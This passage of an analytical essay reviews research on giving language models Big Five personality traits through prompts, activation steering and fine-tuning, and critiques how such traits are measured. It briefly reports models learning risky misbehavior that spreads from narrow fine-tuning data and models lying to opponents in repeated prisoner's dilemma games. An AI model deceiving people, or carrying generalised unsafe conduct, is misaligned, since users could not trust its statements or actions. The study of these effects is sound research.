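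A similar design has worked for a property other than personality. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, which they also rewrote in styles such as German and Shakespearean English. They scored style separately from conduct, and tested conduct on new questions about the same subjects and on six quite different evaluations. A comparison version of the model misbehaved 49% of the time on the new questions and 41% of the time on the other evaluations, so a habit learned from narrow data can also appear in quite different tests.

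In another version, the researchers first trained the model on documents that confined unsafe behavior to a marked context. The two rates fell to 21% and 17%, while the writing styles still carried over. So a model can pick up the style of its training text without all of the behavior. But the result did not replicate reliably in a smaller and a larger model from the same family, so the developer can't assume that her own training would separate style from behavior in the same way.

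### Persona prompts and what a model writes

Prompts are the easiest way to change a trait, so researchers have tested their effects on many behaviors. In the experiments by Han and colleagues and by Kocielnik and colleagues discussed earlier, prompts changed models' self-descriptions without a matching change in task behavior. Other researchers have found large effects on behavior, but some of those behaviors were very close to the wording of the prompt.

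Serapio-García and colleagues (a version of their work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) gave models the further questionnaires described earlier, which measure only self-description. In a separate task, they had models with persona prompts write social-media posts and used a program to estimate the writer's personality from the text. The estimates rose with the models' questionnaire scores.

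The writing task is better evidence because the model had to do something other than rate itself. But a model told that it is extremely friendly and talkative will probably use friendly words, which would be a change of style. In people, as noted earlier, word use explained only about 5% of the variation in self-reported traits. A close match between a model's words and its questionnaire scores therefore suggests a character who displays the trait more openly than most people do.

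A model can take on a character's voice without much change in its conduct. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave models various personas and measured how fully each model spoke as the persona and how far its answers to value-laden questions moved. In most combinations of model and persona, the voice changed strongly but the values changed only a little. The personas were not Big Five profiles, but the result matches the style pattern in the invented table.

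### Persona prompts and safety tests

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested behaviors much less directly related to the prompt. They gave GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models a system prompt made of trait adjectives, then ran standard tests of knowledge, truthfulness and moral judgment. The low-conscientiousness prompt began "I'm extremely unsure, extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy".

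For conscientiousness, they also varied the wording and tone of the prompts and averaged the results:

| Test | High prompt | Low prompt |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86% | 82% |
| Avoiding common false beliefs (TruthfulQA) | 80% | 67% |
| Everyday moral judgment (ETHICS) | 69% | 55% |
| Judgments about duties (ETHICS) | 67% | 62% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | 85% | 82% |
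| Changing an answer when challenged | 29% | 76% |

Answer-changing shows by far the largest effect, but the low prompt describes the model as "extremely unsure". Someone who is unsure should change their answer when challenged, whether or not they are careless. The researchers could test whether this wording explains the effect by removing it from the prompt.

The prompt telling the model to be lazy and negligent lowered every accuracy score, so the results look partly like a general decline in the quality of its answers. The model may be playing a character who doesn't bother to work out the answer. The lower score on the hazardous-knowledge test makes more sense as part of this decline than as a loss of safety, which is how Fitz and colleagues count it. A developer would usually prefer a model to know less about making biological weapons.

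The size of the effect is also uncertain. In their main comparison, Fitz and colleagues found that low conscientiousness reduced models' scores on safety tests by 20 to 40 points. When they averaged over different wordings, scores under the high and low prompts differed by at most about 14 points on any test of accuracy. For general knowledge, they report a difference of 4 points in a table but about 15 points in a worked calculation.

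Many of the differences are reported as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The value for truthfulness is about 2.1, which would be very large in research on people. But the standard deviation here measures variation across rewordings of the prompt and repeated runs, which is much smaller than the variation between people, so a large d doesn't mean the effect is larger than a human one.

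A prompt combining low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism had a more selective effect. It lowered scores on everyday moral judgment by 26 points in GPT-4.1 and 22 points in a large Llama model, while general knowledge scores fell by less than 3 points. However, the prompt describes an unkind, irresponsible character, and a model playing that character would be expected to give immoral answers. It is also unclear why general knowledge scores fell substantially when the prompt specified only low conscientiousness, but hardly at all when it added the other two traits.

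Fitz and colleagues did not run behavioral tasks for all the other traits, but they did give the models the full IPIP-NEO questionnaire under each prompt. Converting their figures back to the five-point scale shows how little the prompts isolated a single trait in GPT-4.1:

| Questionnaire score | No persona | High conscientiousness | Low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 4.05 | 5.00 | 1.10 |
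| Neuroticism | 2.47 | 1.22 | 3.85 |
| Openness | 3.95 | 2.90 | 3.38 |
| Agreeableness | 4.13 | 3.87 | 2.85 |

The prompt for high conscientiousness raised that trait by 0.95 points, but it changed neuroticism by 1.25 and openness by 1.05. Conscientiousness had no room to rise further, but that does not explain why the other two traits changed so much. A researcher could therefore attribute a change in behavior to calmness or conventionality as easily as to conscientiousness.

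### Agreeableness in cooperation games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. For example, if both cooperate, each gets one year in prison, and if both betray, each gets three. If only one betrays, that player goes free and the other gets five years. Whatever the other does, a player gets less prison time by betraying, but both get less if they cooperate than if they both betray. When the game repeats, players can also reward or punish each other's earlier choices.

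The human evidence on which traits predict cooperation is mixed. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* describes work by Kagel and McGee in which agreeableness strongly predicted cooperation in a repeated game. It also describes an experiment by Lönnqvist and colleagues in which low neuroticism and high openness predicted cooperation, but only when the choices had real consequences.

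 Language models play for imaginary prison years, which is closer to the version in which personality did not predict people's decisions.

*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) reports that Sakai and colleagues used prompts to give GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 personalities based on the Big Five Inventory, then had them play a game repeatedly. Agreeableness led all three models to cooperate, so a less agreeable opponent might be able to exploit them.

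In teams of agents, the effect of a personality prompt seems to depend on whether it raises or lowers the trait. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) describes teams of agents prompted with adjectives such as "kind, warm, sympathetic" or "unkind, cold, harsh". Agreeableness was the only Big Five trait whose adjectives significantly changed how the team communicated. Making agents less agreeable had large effects, while making them more agreeable added little, probably because developers already train models to be cooperative. GPT-4.1's questionnaire scores fit this explanation. Its agreeableness started at 4.13, so a prompt could raise it by less than a point but lower it by more than three.

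Steering produces similar changes without any adjectives in the prompt. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) measured how often players lied when they could communicate during a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The median lying rate was 0.70 for the unsteered model. Against an altruistic opponent, it fell to 0.00 with steering toward agreeableness and 0.10 with steering toward conscientiousness. Against a selfish opponent, the rates were 0.10 and 0.20, respectively.

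Steering both players toward agreeableness reduced the pair's total years in prison by 60% compared with unsteered players. But players steered toward agreeableness or conscientiousness also got the worst individual results. We would expect both results if steering made players cooperate even against their own interests. This is some of the better evidence that changing agreeableness can change a choice involving personal sacrifice. The evidence that agreeableness in particular is responsible is weaker, because steering toward conscientiousness reduced lying nearly as much.

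### Steering one internal feature

Zhang and colleagues tried to change each trait by adjusting a single feature inside an eight-billion-parameter model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal signals into many separate features. To find candidates, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions for each trait. Each pair described two reactions to the same situation, such as a boss relying on someone to finish a project, with one reaction high in the trait and the other low. They kept features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than the other, then checked that turning each feature up or down changed the model's replies.

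The researchers tested the chosen features on TRAIT, the situational judgment test in which a model advises a user. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that recommended the high-trait option, first for each method's higher setting and then for its lower setting.

| Trait | Original model | Internal feature | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71 | 78 / 63 | 76 / 61 |
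| Conscientiousness | 87 | 90 / 83 | 86 / 82 |
| Extraversion | 45 | 66 / 40 | 57 / 21 |
| Neuroticism | 21 | 44 / 10 | 22 / 13 |
| Openness | 52 | 54 / 52 | 62 / 40 |

The feature had a much larger effect than the prompt on neuroticism, while the prompt had a larger effect on openness and extraversion. Both had small effects on conscientiousness, partly because the original model already gave conscientious advice 87% of the time.

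A third method shows why researchers should steer a trait in both directions and check whether steering damages the model's answers. It added the average difference between high-trait and low-trait signals to the model. Steering toward high conscientiousness reduced the score from 87% to 72%, and steering toward low conscientiousness reduced it to 76%, so the method was probably disrupting the model more than changing the trait. Steering toward high neuroticism gave a score of 93%, but only 14% of the answers were valid. In one reply, the model said more than 20 times that it felt stuck.

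Zhang and colleagues then used their features on SocialEval, a test of interpersonal skills based on social scripts. Turning conscientiousness down reduced the teamwork score from 61% to 43%, while turning it up raised the score only to 63%. The score for managing responsibility was 45% at the low setting, 57% at the original setting and 62% at the high setting. These are plausible effects of conscientiousness, but all 11 abilities in the conscientiousness table improved from the low to the high setting, including persuasion and information processing. Since the table gives only selected abilities, the results don't rule out a general change in quality.

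The effects on other traits are also hard to explain. The neuroticism feature raised the score for social warmth by 9 points between its low and high settings, while the agreeableness feature raised it by only 1. Some scores depend on very few questions. Extraversion appeared to raise artistic skill from 46% to 77%, but these percentages match 6 and 10 correct answers out of 13.

Four abilities have the same scores to four decimal places under extraversion and neuroticism steering, in both directions. Two different features are unlikely to produce this by chance, so it may be a copying error. Until someone checks these results, the advice test is safer evidence, although it measures what a model recommends rather than what it does.

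Steering also seems to work better when the model chooses from a list. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then found directions in its internal signals that tracked the characters' scores. Steering along these directions reliably changed which statements, such as "I am the life of the party", the model chose to describe itself. It had limited influence on open-ended writing, and extra context in the prompt could easily override it. Choosing such statements is nearly the same as answering a questionnaire, so the change in those choices is less informative about behavior than the limited effect on writing.

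### Changing the weights

Prompting and steering don't change a model's weights, so their results may not apply to the developer's fine-tuned model. There is much less evidence about training, and most of it is about questionnaire answers or conversation.

In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on long essays that were each linked to a Big Five profile. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the text, with two methods that use preferences between texts. Training made the models' IPIP-NEO answers more stable when the prompt was reworded, but it did not reliably give the models the intended profiles. The researchers conclude that such essays contain too few cues to personality.

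After training, a model can answer a questionnaire consistently without having the trait its developer wanted. The experiment doesn't show whether training changed the model's behavior, because it measured the outcome with another questionnaire.

In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) also tested conversations. Their method turns a target profile into 64 learned vectors, which they place before the model's input like an invisible prompt. They train these vectors on dialogues and questionnaire answers that match the target. They then train a small set of added weights to make the conversation more natural without losing the trait.

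As a test of the result, two agents with different random profiles talked for ten turns, and a judge said which one showed more of a trait. The topics were chosen to bring out that trait, such as daily habits for conscientiousness. A judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | What changes | Judges' accuracy, three models | Human accuracy, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
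| Numerical persona prompt | Input text | 64%, 65%, 51% | 73% |
| Steering | Internal signals | 77%, 74%, 80% | 79% |
| DPG | Weights | 67%, 63%, 70% | 70% |
| FATE-5 | Learned input and added weights | 75%, 76%, 73% | 79% |

By the formula given earlier for comparing two people, 75% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 between the target trait and the impression it makes. This is much stronger than the link between extraversion and how much people talk, but these profiles covered the whole range of each trait, and the topics gave the agents opportunities to show it.

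DPG, a method from earlier work that adjusts a model's weights to fit a profile, is the clearest example of weight training in the table. It did about as well as the persona prompt on two models and better on the third. In FATE-5, most of the effect came from the learned input. Removing the final stage, which trains added weights, lowered accuracy on one model only from 75% to 71%, and with 100 conversations per method, that difference could be chance. So FATE-5 is weak evidence that changing the weights gives a model a trait.

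Leaving out the questionnaire training had a much larger effect, reducing accuracy from 75% to 51%. In this system, learning to describe itself in a certain way apparently helped the model talk that way, a link between self-description and behavior that has been hard to find in other experiments. The questionnaires weren't necessary, though, because another method trained on the same dialogues reached 77% without them. The agents also only had to talk about tidy habits, which is still close to the training text, and didn't have to tidy anything.

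About 30,000 of the training examples for FATE-5 came from BIG5-CHAT, a collection of dialogues in which each speaker has a high or low level of one trait. Li, Liu and colleagues created BIG5-CHAT in 2025, fine-tuned models on it, and gave them questionnaires and reasoning tests. Models trained toward high conscientiousness, high agreeableness, low extraversion or low neuroticism scored higher on the reasoning tests than models trained toward the opposite level of the same trait.

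Reasoning tests are very different from everyday dialogue, so trait training did affect results far from the training text. But reasoning is an ability, and the invented table shows why a change in ability does not establish a trait. Careful, calm speakers may explain themselves more clearly, and a model could learn to reason better from their text without becoming more likely to finish a dull job. Comparing the high version with one trained on equally clear but neutral dialogue would help show whether the trait or the clarity of the text improved the reasoning.

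### Missing parts of the design

The next table compares the behaviors these researchers measured with the developer's design. "None" means that no study described here included that comparison.

| Part of the design | Persona prompt | Steering | Weight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near behavior | Social-media posts | Advice to users | Rated conversation |
| Further behavior | Team communication, repeated games | Social scripts, lying in games | None |
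| Far behavior | Knowledge and moral tests | None | Reasoning tests only |
| Behaviors of the other four traits | Questionnaires only | Selected social skills | None |
| Neutral comparison | Prompt for a middle level of the trait | None | None |

The neutral prompts from Fitz and colleagues told models to be neither high nor low in a trait. These prompts changed the models too, because a model's usual personality is not neutral. A comparable test for steering would be to add a random signal of the same strength.

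The research gaps are largest for training a model's weights, the method the developer wants to use. No study described here trained high, low and neutral versions of a model on matched text and then measured a conscientious behavior that was not in the training text. None tested whether such a model keeps a promise through a long task. BIG5-CHAT supplies dialogues for the high and low versions, so a researcher would mainly need to add matched neutral dialogues and the behavioral tasks.

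## Why might a behavioral test fail to show that a model has a trait?

Suppose the developer runs the tests that nobody has run yet. Her conscientious model passes if it writes more of its promised totals than the neutral version does, and fails otherwise. Either result could lead her to the wrong conclusion about whether the model has the trait, because she chose the test based on research on people, and a fine-tuned model differs from a person in several ways that could affect the result.

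### Differences between people and changes in one model

Two things that are correlated across people need not change together in one person. Tall people weigh more on average, but someone who gains ten kilograms doesn't get taller. Most of the human evidence about traits and behavior consists of correlations across people, whereas the developer has deliberately changed a single model, so behaviors that go together in people need not change together in her model.

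Suppose that in people, extraversion correlates 0.5 with talking and 0.6 with pressing one's own suggestions, and the two behaviors are otherwise unrelated. They then correlate 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 with each other. This correlation is compatible with two ways that training could raise a model's talking by one standard deviation. Training could raise extraversion by two standard deviations, which would also raise pressing suggestions by 1.2 standard deviations. Or it could affect only talking, and the model would press its suggestions no harder than before.

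This problem weakens the evidence from a failed test more than the evidence from a passed one. If the model talks more but is no more assertive, the two behaviors may have separate causes in models, and the model could still have some stable tendency that people don't have. The failure still counts against calling the model extraverted, because that word implies assertiveness as well as talking. A pass is harder to explain away, because if the model became more assertive when no training example showed assertiveness, something must connect the two behaviors.

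Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that researchers can change one thing in a model and observe the effect on the same system, which psychologists can rarely do with people. The developer could do this by training several dozen versions on different examples and in different amounts. If talking and assertiveness rise and fall together across these versions, she has found a link in models and doesn't have to assume that the one found in people applies to them.

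She would still have to say which models the link applies to. According to the same paper, researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a representative sample of models. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many came from a few original models.

### Behavior that was already in the text

Criterion contamination casts doubt only on passing results. If the fine-tuning examples include someone keeping a promise through a dull job, a model that does the same may just be repeating what it learned. The developer can search her 2,000 examples for such passages and remove them.

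A researcher can also keep the training and test materials separate. Cho and colleagues used different questionnaires for training and evaluation, and added conversations as a further test. Using different questionnaires prevents a model from scoring well by memorizing particular items, but personality questionnaires cover the same habits in similar words, so some overlap remains.

The model's pretraining text is a bigger problem. It contains many descriptions of dependable people, and perhaps the research on how they behave. After fine-tuning on orderly replies, the model might imitate such a person in other ways too, including by keeping promises. Searching the fine-tuning examples would not reveal this influence.

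One could argue that this is how a model acquires a trait, not contamination, since people also learn from others what a dependable person does. That is a good argument if the developer only wants to know how her model will act. It is weaker if she wants to claim that the model has the same trait as people, because the model may have learned a popular idea of the trait.

She could separate these possibilities by testing behaviors that people wrongly associate with a trait. For example, observers mistake hedging for a sign of openness. If a model hedges more after training toward openness, and the training examples didn't hedge, it is probably following the stereotype. The human differences are small, so she would need a lot of text to detect this.

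### Characters on request

GPT-4o mini described itself as extremely conscientious or extremely careless depending on its prompt, even though its weights did not change. Someone could conclude that the model has neither trait and that a behavioral test only measures the character it is playing.

This objection makes a pass weaker evidence that the model has the trait, especially when a persona prompt produced the pass. It can also make a failure weaker evidence that the model lacks the trait, because a task that looks like an exam might lead every version of the model to work carefully, hiding a difference that appears in ordinary use.

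People can play characters too. An actor who plays a miser may be generous at home, and his performance isn't evidence that he has no personality. We judge his personality by how he behaves when he isn't playing a part. But it is hard to say when a model isn't playing one. Even if the prompt doesn't mention a character, chat training has already taught the model to act as a helpful assistant.

The developer can at least test how easily an instruction overrides the trained behavior. In the earlier invented results, the trait-like high version wrote 64% of its promised totals and the neutral version 49%. Suppose she adds a mild instruction such as "Don't worry too much about the details", and the high version's rate falls to 58% and the neutral version's to 25%. The instruction would then have weakened the trained tendency less than it weakened the model's usual behavior. If both rates fell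 to 25%, she could claim the trait only for conversations without such an instruction.

### Choices that cost nothing

A behavioral test may fail to show a model's trait because the model may have nothing at stake. Someone who stays late to check a colleague's figures gives up an evening, but a model that gives up turns in a game loses only points, and nobody knows whether that matters to it. In the cooperation experiment by Lönnqvist and colleagues described earlier, personality predicted people's decisions only when those decisions had real consequences.

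Passing a test is weaker evidence of a trait when the test requires no sacrifice, because giving away worthless points isn't very generous. Such a test can also miss a trait. Sorting 100 receipts separates conscientious people from careless ones because the job is boring. If nothing about the job discourages the model, the versions high and low in conscientiousness may both finish it, and the developer will find no difference even though one might appear under pressure.

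Helping others and persevering are hard for people for reasons that may not apply to a model, so these behaviors may be weaker evidence of a trait in a model than in a person. This problem is less serious for swearing, expressing gratitude and using long words, which psychologists count as behavior related to traits even though people find them easy.

A researcher can attach a penalty to the choice, vary its size and check whether the model's behavior changes. In the task with shared turns, for example, the model could lose one, three or five points for each turn it spends on the other agent's problems. If it gives up 30% of its turns whatever the penalty, the points probably don't affect its decision. If the share falls from 60% to 30% to 10% as the penalty rises, helping competes with scoring points. A version trained to be agreeable should then help more at each penalty level. This would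 show that the model gives up something that otherwise guides its choices, though it would not prove that the model minds losing points.

### Answers that change with the wording

A person's conscientiousness changes slowly over many years, but a model's questionnaire score can change when a researcher reorders the questions. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues measured the size of these changes in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

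The researchers tested 29 models and used 23 of them in the comparisons of wording and conversation history. The models answered the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory and 27 items about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers usually gave each model the questions in 250 random orders and kept its earlier answers in the conversation. In most experiments, they set the temperature to 0, so random sampling could not explain the differences between runs.

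For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of a model's answers across runs. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answers 4 in nine of ten runs and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3.

A change of 0.3 in one answer may not affect the trait score much. If the answers to the nine conscientiousness items varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.1. But a particular question order could push several answers in the same direction, and averaging would then reduce the variation less. The researchers didn't ask people to answer the questions repeatedly in different orders, so it is hard to say whether 0.3 is unusual.

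Several changes that might have made the answers steadier did not:

- **Reasoning before answering** made answers more variable between runs, although most models became more certain of each answer. A chain of reasoning can apparently lead to a confident 2 in one run and a confident 4 in the next.
- **Items adapted for models** were no steadier than the originals. For example, the researchers changed "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects".
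- **Keeping the conversation history** made answers more variable in models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, but less variable in larger ones.
- **Persona prompts** had mixed effects. A Buddhist monk persona gave steadier answers than the ordinary assistant, while a persona with schizophrenia gave more variable ones. The second result could simply be faithful role-play.

The finding about conversation history in large models comes from only four models. The researchers report p < 0.001 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, but with four pairs of values, a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.125, so they must have counted something smaller than a model, such as individual questions, as a separate observation. The result may be right for those four models, but it is weak evidence about large models in general.

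Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behavior, but their data don't show this because, as they acknowledge, they measured only questionnaire answers. Behavior can be more or less stable than such answers. In experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, stereotyping was more stable than self-description, and sycophancy was less stable.

Variation is a problem only if it is large compared with the effect of the trait. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *The Unsampled Truth*, using 13 small open models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters). They gave each model five personas and varied four parts of the prompt without changing its meaning: the wording of the persona, the instruction, the wording of the item and the answer symbols, such as 1–5 or A–E. Five versions of each part gave 625 prompts for every combination of persona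 and item.

The researchers compared two prompts by how far, on average, the answer probabilities from one would have to move along the scale to match those from the other. If one prompt always produced a 4 and another produced 4 and 5 equally often, the distance would be 0.5. On the Big Five Inventory, prompts with the same meaning differed by about 0.5 to 1.05 scale points on average. Changing the instruction or the answer symbols usually had a larger effect than rewording the persona or the item.

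They then calculated how much of the explained variation came from these irrelevant changes:

artifact share = variation explained by the four irrelevant parts / (variation explained by those parts + variation explained by the persona)

If the irrelevant parts explained 30% of the variation and the persona explained 20%, the artifact share would be 30/50, or 60%. The share was above half for most items in most of the models, and for some items even in the 14-billion-parameter ones. This may be partly because the persona descriptions contain little information about the Big Five. Larger models might do better, so these results shouldn't be applied to leading commercial systems.

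Other researchers have found more stability. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that answers to repeated questionnaires contain stable information about which model gave them, although identifying a model is harder across languages than within one. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also finds relatively stable profiles, with personality traits more stable than symptoms. It adds that the profiles may reflect common patterns in language, and it does not compare them with behavior. Stable answers therefore don't establish that a model's behavior is equally stable.

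If a model's behavior changes with the wording of a test, both a pass and a failure can be misleading. A developer who uses only one wording might see a difference that disappears under another, or miss one that appears under most others. Meyer and colleagues argue that a profile describes a model only if it reappears with different items, framings and tasks.

People are inconsistent too. In Fleeson's research, only their averages were stable, so it would be unfair to expect more of a model. The developer should run each task with many wordings, orders and conversation histories, using the same set for every version of the model. She could also adapt the design of Schwager and colleagues by replacing the personas with her trained versions. If the training explains much less of the variation in promise-keeping than the wording does, the trait won't be much use for predicting what the model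 does.

### Do models differ along five dimensions?

Psychologists use five traits because people's answers to personality questionnaires fall into five groups. If models' answers don't, models may not have a separate trait of conscientiousness, even when a questionnaire gives them a score for it.

Sühr and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Each model completed the 60-item BFI-2 as 100 different characters. They then used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which items should go together and then measure how well the answers fit that grouping. A common measure of fit, the comparative fit index, is 0 when the grouping is no better than treating all items as unrelated and 1 when it fits perfectly. Researchers usually want at least 0.95.

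| Respondents | One factor per trait | Three facets per trait | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

The models' figures come from the version in which they could see their earlier answers. The human figure of 0.71 comes from a different Big Five questionnaire.

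People don't reach 0.95 either, so a low figure alone doesn't distinguish models from people. The researchers found better evidence when they divided each trait into its three facets, which improved the fit for people but made it much worse for both GPT models. When they added a factor for the tendency to agree, the fit for people became about acceptable, but the calculation failed to reach a solution for any of the models.

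Llama 2's answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, which would normally indicate excellent reliability, but a structure with one factor per trait had a fit of only 0.49. Sühr and colleagues conclude that alpha can't be interpreted as reliability when the assumed structure doesn't fit. But 100 questionnaires is a small sample for 60 items, which tends to make the fit look worse. All three language models also date from 2023.

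In a July 2026 study, Zierahn and colleagues found the original human items unsuitable for models, then gave the most suitable of five inventories to 244 models from 49 families.

Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. The four traits that merged into one had correlations of at least 0.92. Two scales that correlate at 0.92 share about 85% of their variation (0.92 squared). Even if two questionnaires for the same trait agreed perfectly, their correlation would be at most 0.08 higher, far short of the average gap of 0.40 that Serapio-García and colleagues require.

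The merged traits mainly make passing a behavioral test weaker evidence for a particular trait. Models with high conscientiousness scores will nearly always score high on the other merged traits too, so if these models keep their promises, any of those traits could explain the result. Failing the test is also less informative, because a score that doesn't measure conscientiousness can't be expected to predict conscientious behavior.

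Factor analysis finds a dimension only if the respondents differ on it. If every child in a class gets nearly full marks in both spelling and arithmetic, you can't tell from their marks that these are separate skills. Developers train most chat models toward the same helpful, calm manner, so the models may differ too little for factor analysis to separate their traits. Models trained to differ on one trait at a time might show a clearer structure. In the experiment by Sühr and colleagues, the characters that models played did differ, and the five factors still didn't appear, but newer models may be better at playing characters.

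The developer can check this without another questionnaire by training versions of the model toward each of the five traits and measuring behaviors for all five, as in the worked design, to see whether the behaviors separate in the expected way. If four sets of behaviors always change together, she should probably describe one general tendency instead of four traits.

### Six conditions for personality

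In their position paper *LLMs Aren't Human* (March 2026), Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues list six conditions that psychologists usually set for a trait, and review other researchers' findings on whether models' answers to personality tests meet each one.

| Condition | Reasons to think models meet it | Reasons to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Traits are internal factors | Answers are often consistent within and between questionnaires | Answers vary with the test format and may only reflect word probabilities |
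| Traits are stable over time | Some repeated tests gave similar scores | Retest reliability is often missing, and one study found limited stability |
| Traits are consistent across situations | A fixed architecture could produce a core pattern | Scores change with prompts, personas and conversation partners |
| Traits describe differences between individuals | Some studies found different profiles | Most models have a similar, socially desirable profile |
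| Traits influence and predict behavior | Persona prompts changed posts, essays and risk-taking | Self-reports did not consistently predict bias, honesty or sycophancy |
| Traits are suitable summaries of behavior | They offer a standard vocabulary | Many items don't apply, and models often refuse to answer |

They conclude that models don't fully meet any of the six conditions, so the tests don't measure an equivalent of human personality. Later evidence mostly supports the doubts about differences between models and about whether items written for humans suit models. Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* that scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match what models did in realistic tasks, and that some of the correlations were negative.

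However, "fully" is a demanding standard that people might not meet either, since their behavior also varies a lot between situations. It would be more useful to know how far models fall short of people on each condition, but a review of mixed findings can't show this. Stability over time also means something different for models, because a model's weights stay the same until its developer changes them, and then they may change suddenly.

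A behavioral test can provide evidence for only some of the conditions for having a trait. If the developer's model keeps its promises across many tasks and wordings, that would be evidence of consistency across situations. If its questionnaire score had predicted this, the score would also be relevant to behavior. Neither result would establish that an internal factor caused the behavior.

### Is a stable pattern of behavior enough?

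People who defend using trait words for models can point to how we use those words for people. A neighbor is dependable if she returns what she borrows and arrives when she said she would. We can call her dependable without knowing whether this comes from her genes, her upbringing or a fear of disapproval. Buss and Craik's theory of traits, described earlier, rests on a similar idea.

On this view, a trait is a stable pattern of behavior, whatever produces it. If a fine-tuned model regularly finishes dull work, admits its mistakes and keeps its promises, it is conscientious, even though fine-tuning made it so. The objection about characters is also much weaker. If a model plays a conscientious character in every conversation, including long and unpleasant ones, anyone who relies on the model is relying on that character.

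Defenders of this view need a way to exclude trivial patterns. A model that ends every reply with a checklist behaves consistently, but that habit alone isn't conscientiousness. Defenders can therefore require successful predictions in new situations. Before testing, the developer would write down what a conscientious model should do in, say, twenty situations unlike the training text. Her predictions would have to hold across different wordings and be more accurate than predictions based on simpler explanations, such as longer replies or a general improvement in quality.

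This is a demanding test, and the critics could accept most of it. Sühr and colleagues object in *Position* to studies in which almost any result would seem to confirm a claim about traits, and they want tests that such a claim could easily fail. Zierahn and colleagues recommend in their March paper evaluating what models do in particular tasks and contexts. They also allow that models may have stable characteristics of their own, such as how strictly they follow instructions. Both camps could run the developer's twenty tests and agree on the scores.

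Even if a model behaves as a trait predicts, the behavior could have different causes. Suppose two models pass all twenty tests of conscientiousness. In one, a single internal feature influences all the behaviors, and turning that feature down weakens them all. In the other, training has produced twenty separate habits. Someone who defines a trait as a pattern of behavior would call both models conscientious. By the standard of Borsboom and colleagues, the tests could validly measure conscientiousness only in the first model, where a single attribute causes the results.

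This disagreement matters in practice because twenty separate habits give little reason to expect the right behavior in a twenty-first situation, while a common cause gives some. So we think even a developer who cares only about prediction should look for a common cause, for example by steering the internal feature and checking whether untested behaviors also change.

A critic and a defender would also disagree about what has the trait. If a one-sentence instruction can reverse the pattern, the critic would say that the model has no trait of its own, since a conscientious person doesn't become careless whenever someone suggests it. The defender could answer that the trait belongs to the model together with its usual prompt, which is what users interact with. That answer is adequate for a company that controls the prompt, but not for one that releases the weights for anyone to use.

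Even if the pattern had a single cause and resisted contrary instructions, people would still disagree about whether to call the model "conscientious". When we call a person conscientious, we also expect them to have certain feelings, such as guilt about a missed deadline, and none of the twenty tests measures feelings. Critics might prefer a narrower name such as "task persistence", partly because human words encourage users to treat models as people. Defenders would keep "conscientious" because it is a familiar word that summarizes the behavior. More behavioral tests probably wouldn't settle this, because both sides would already agree about what the model does.
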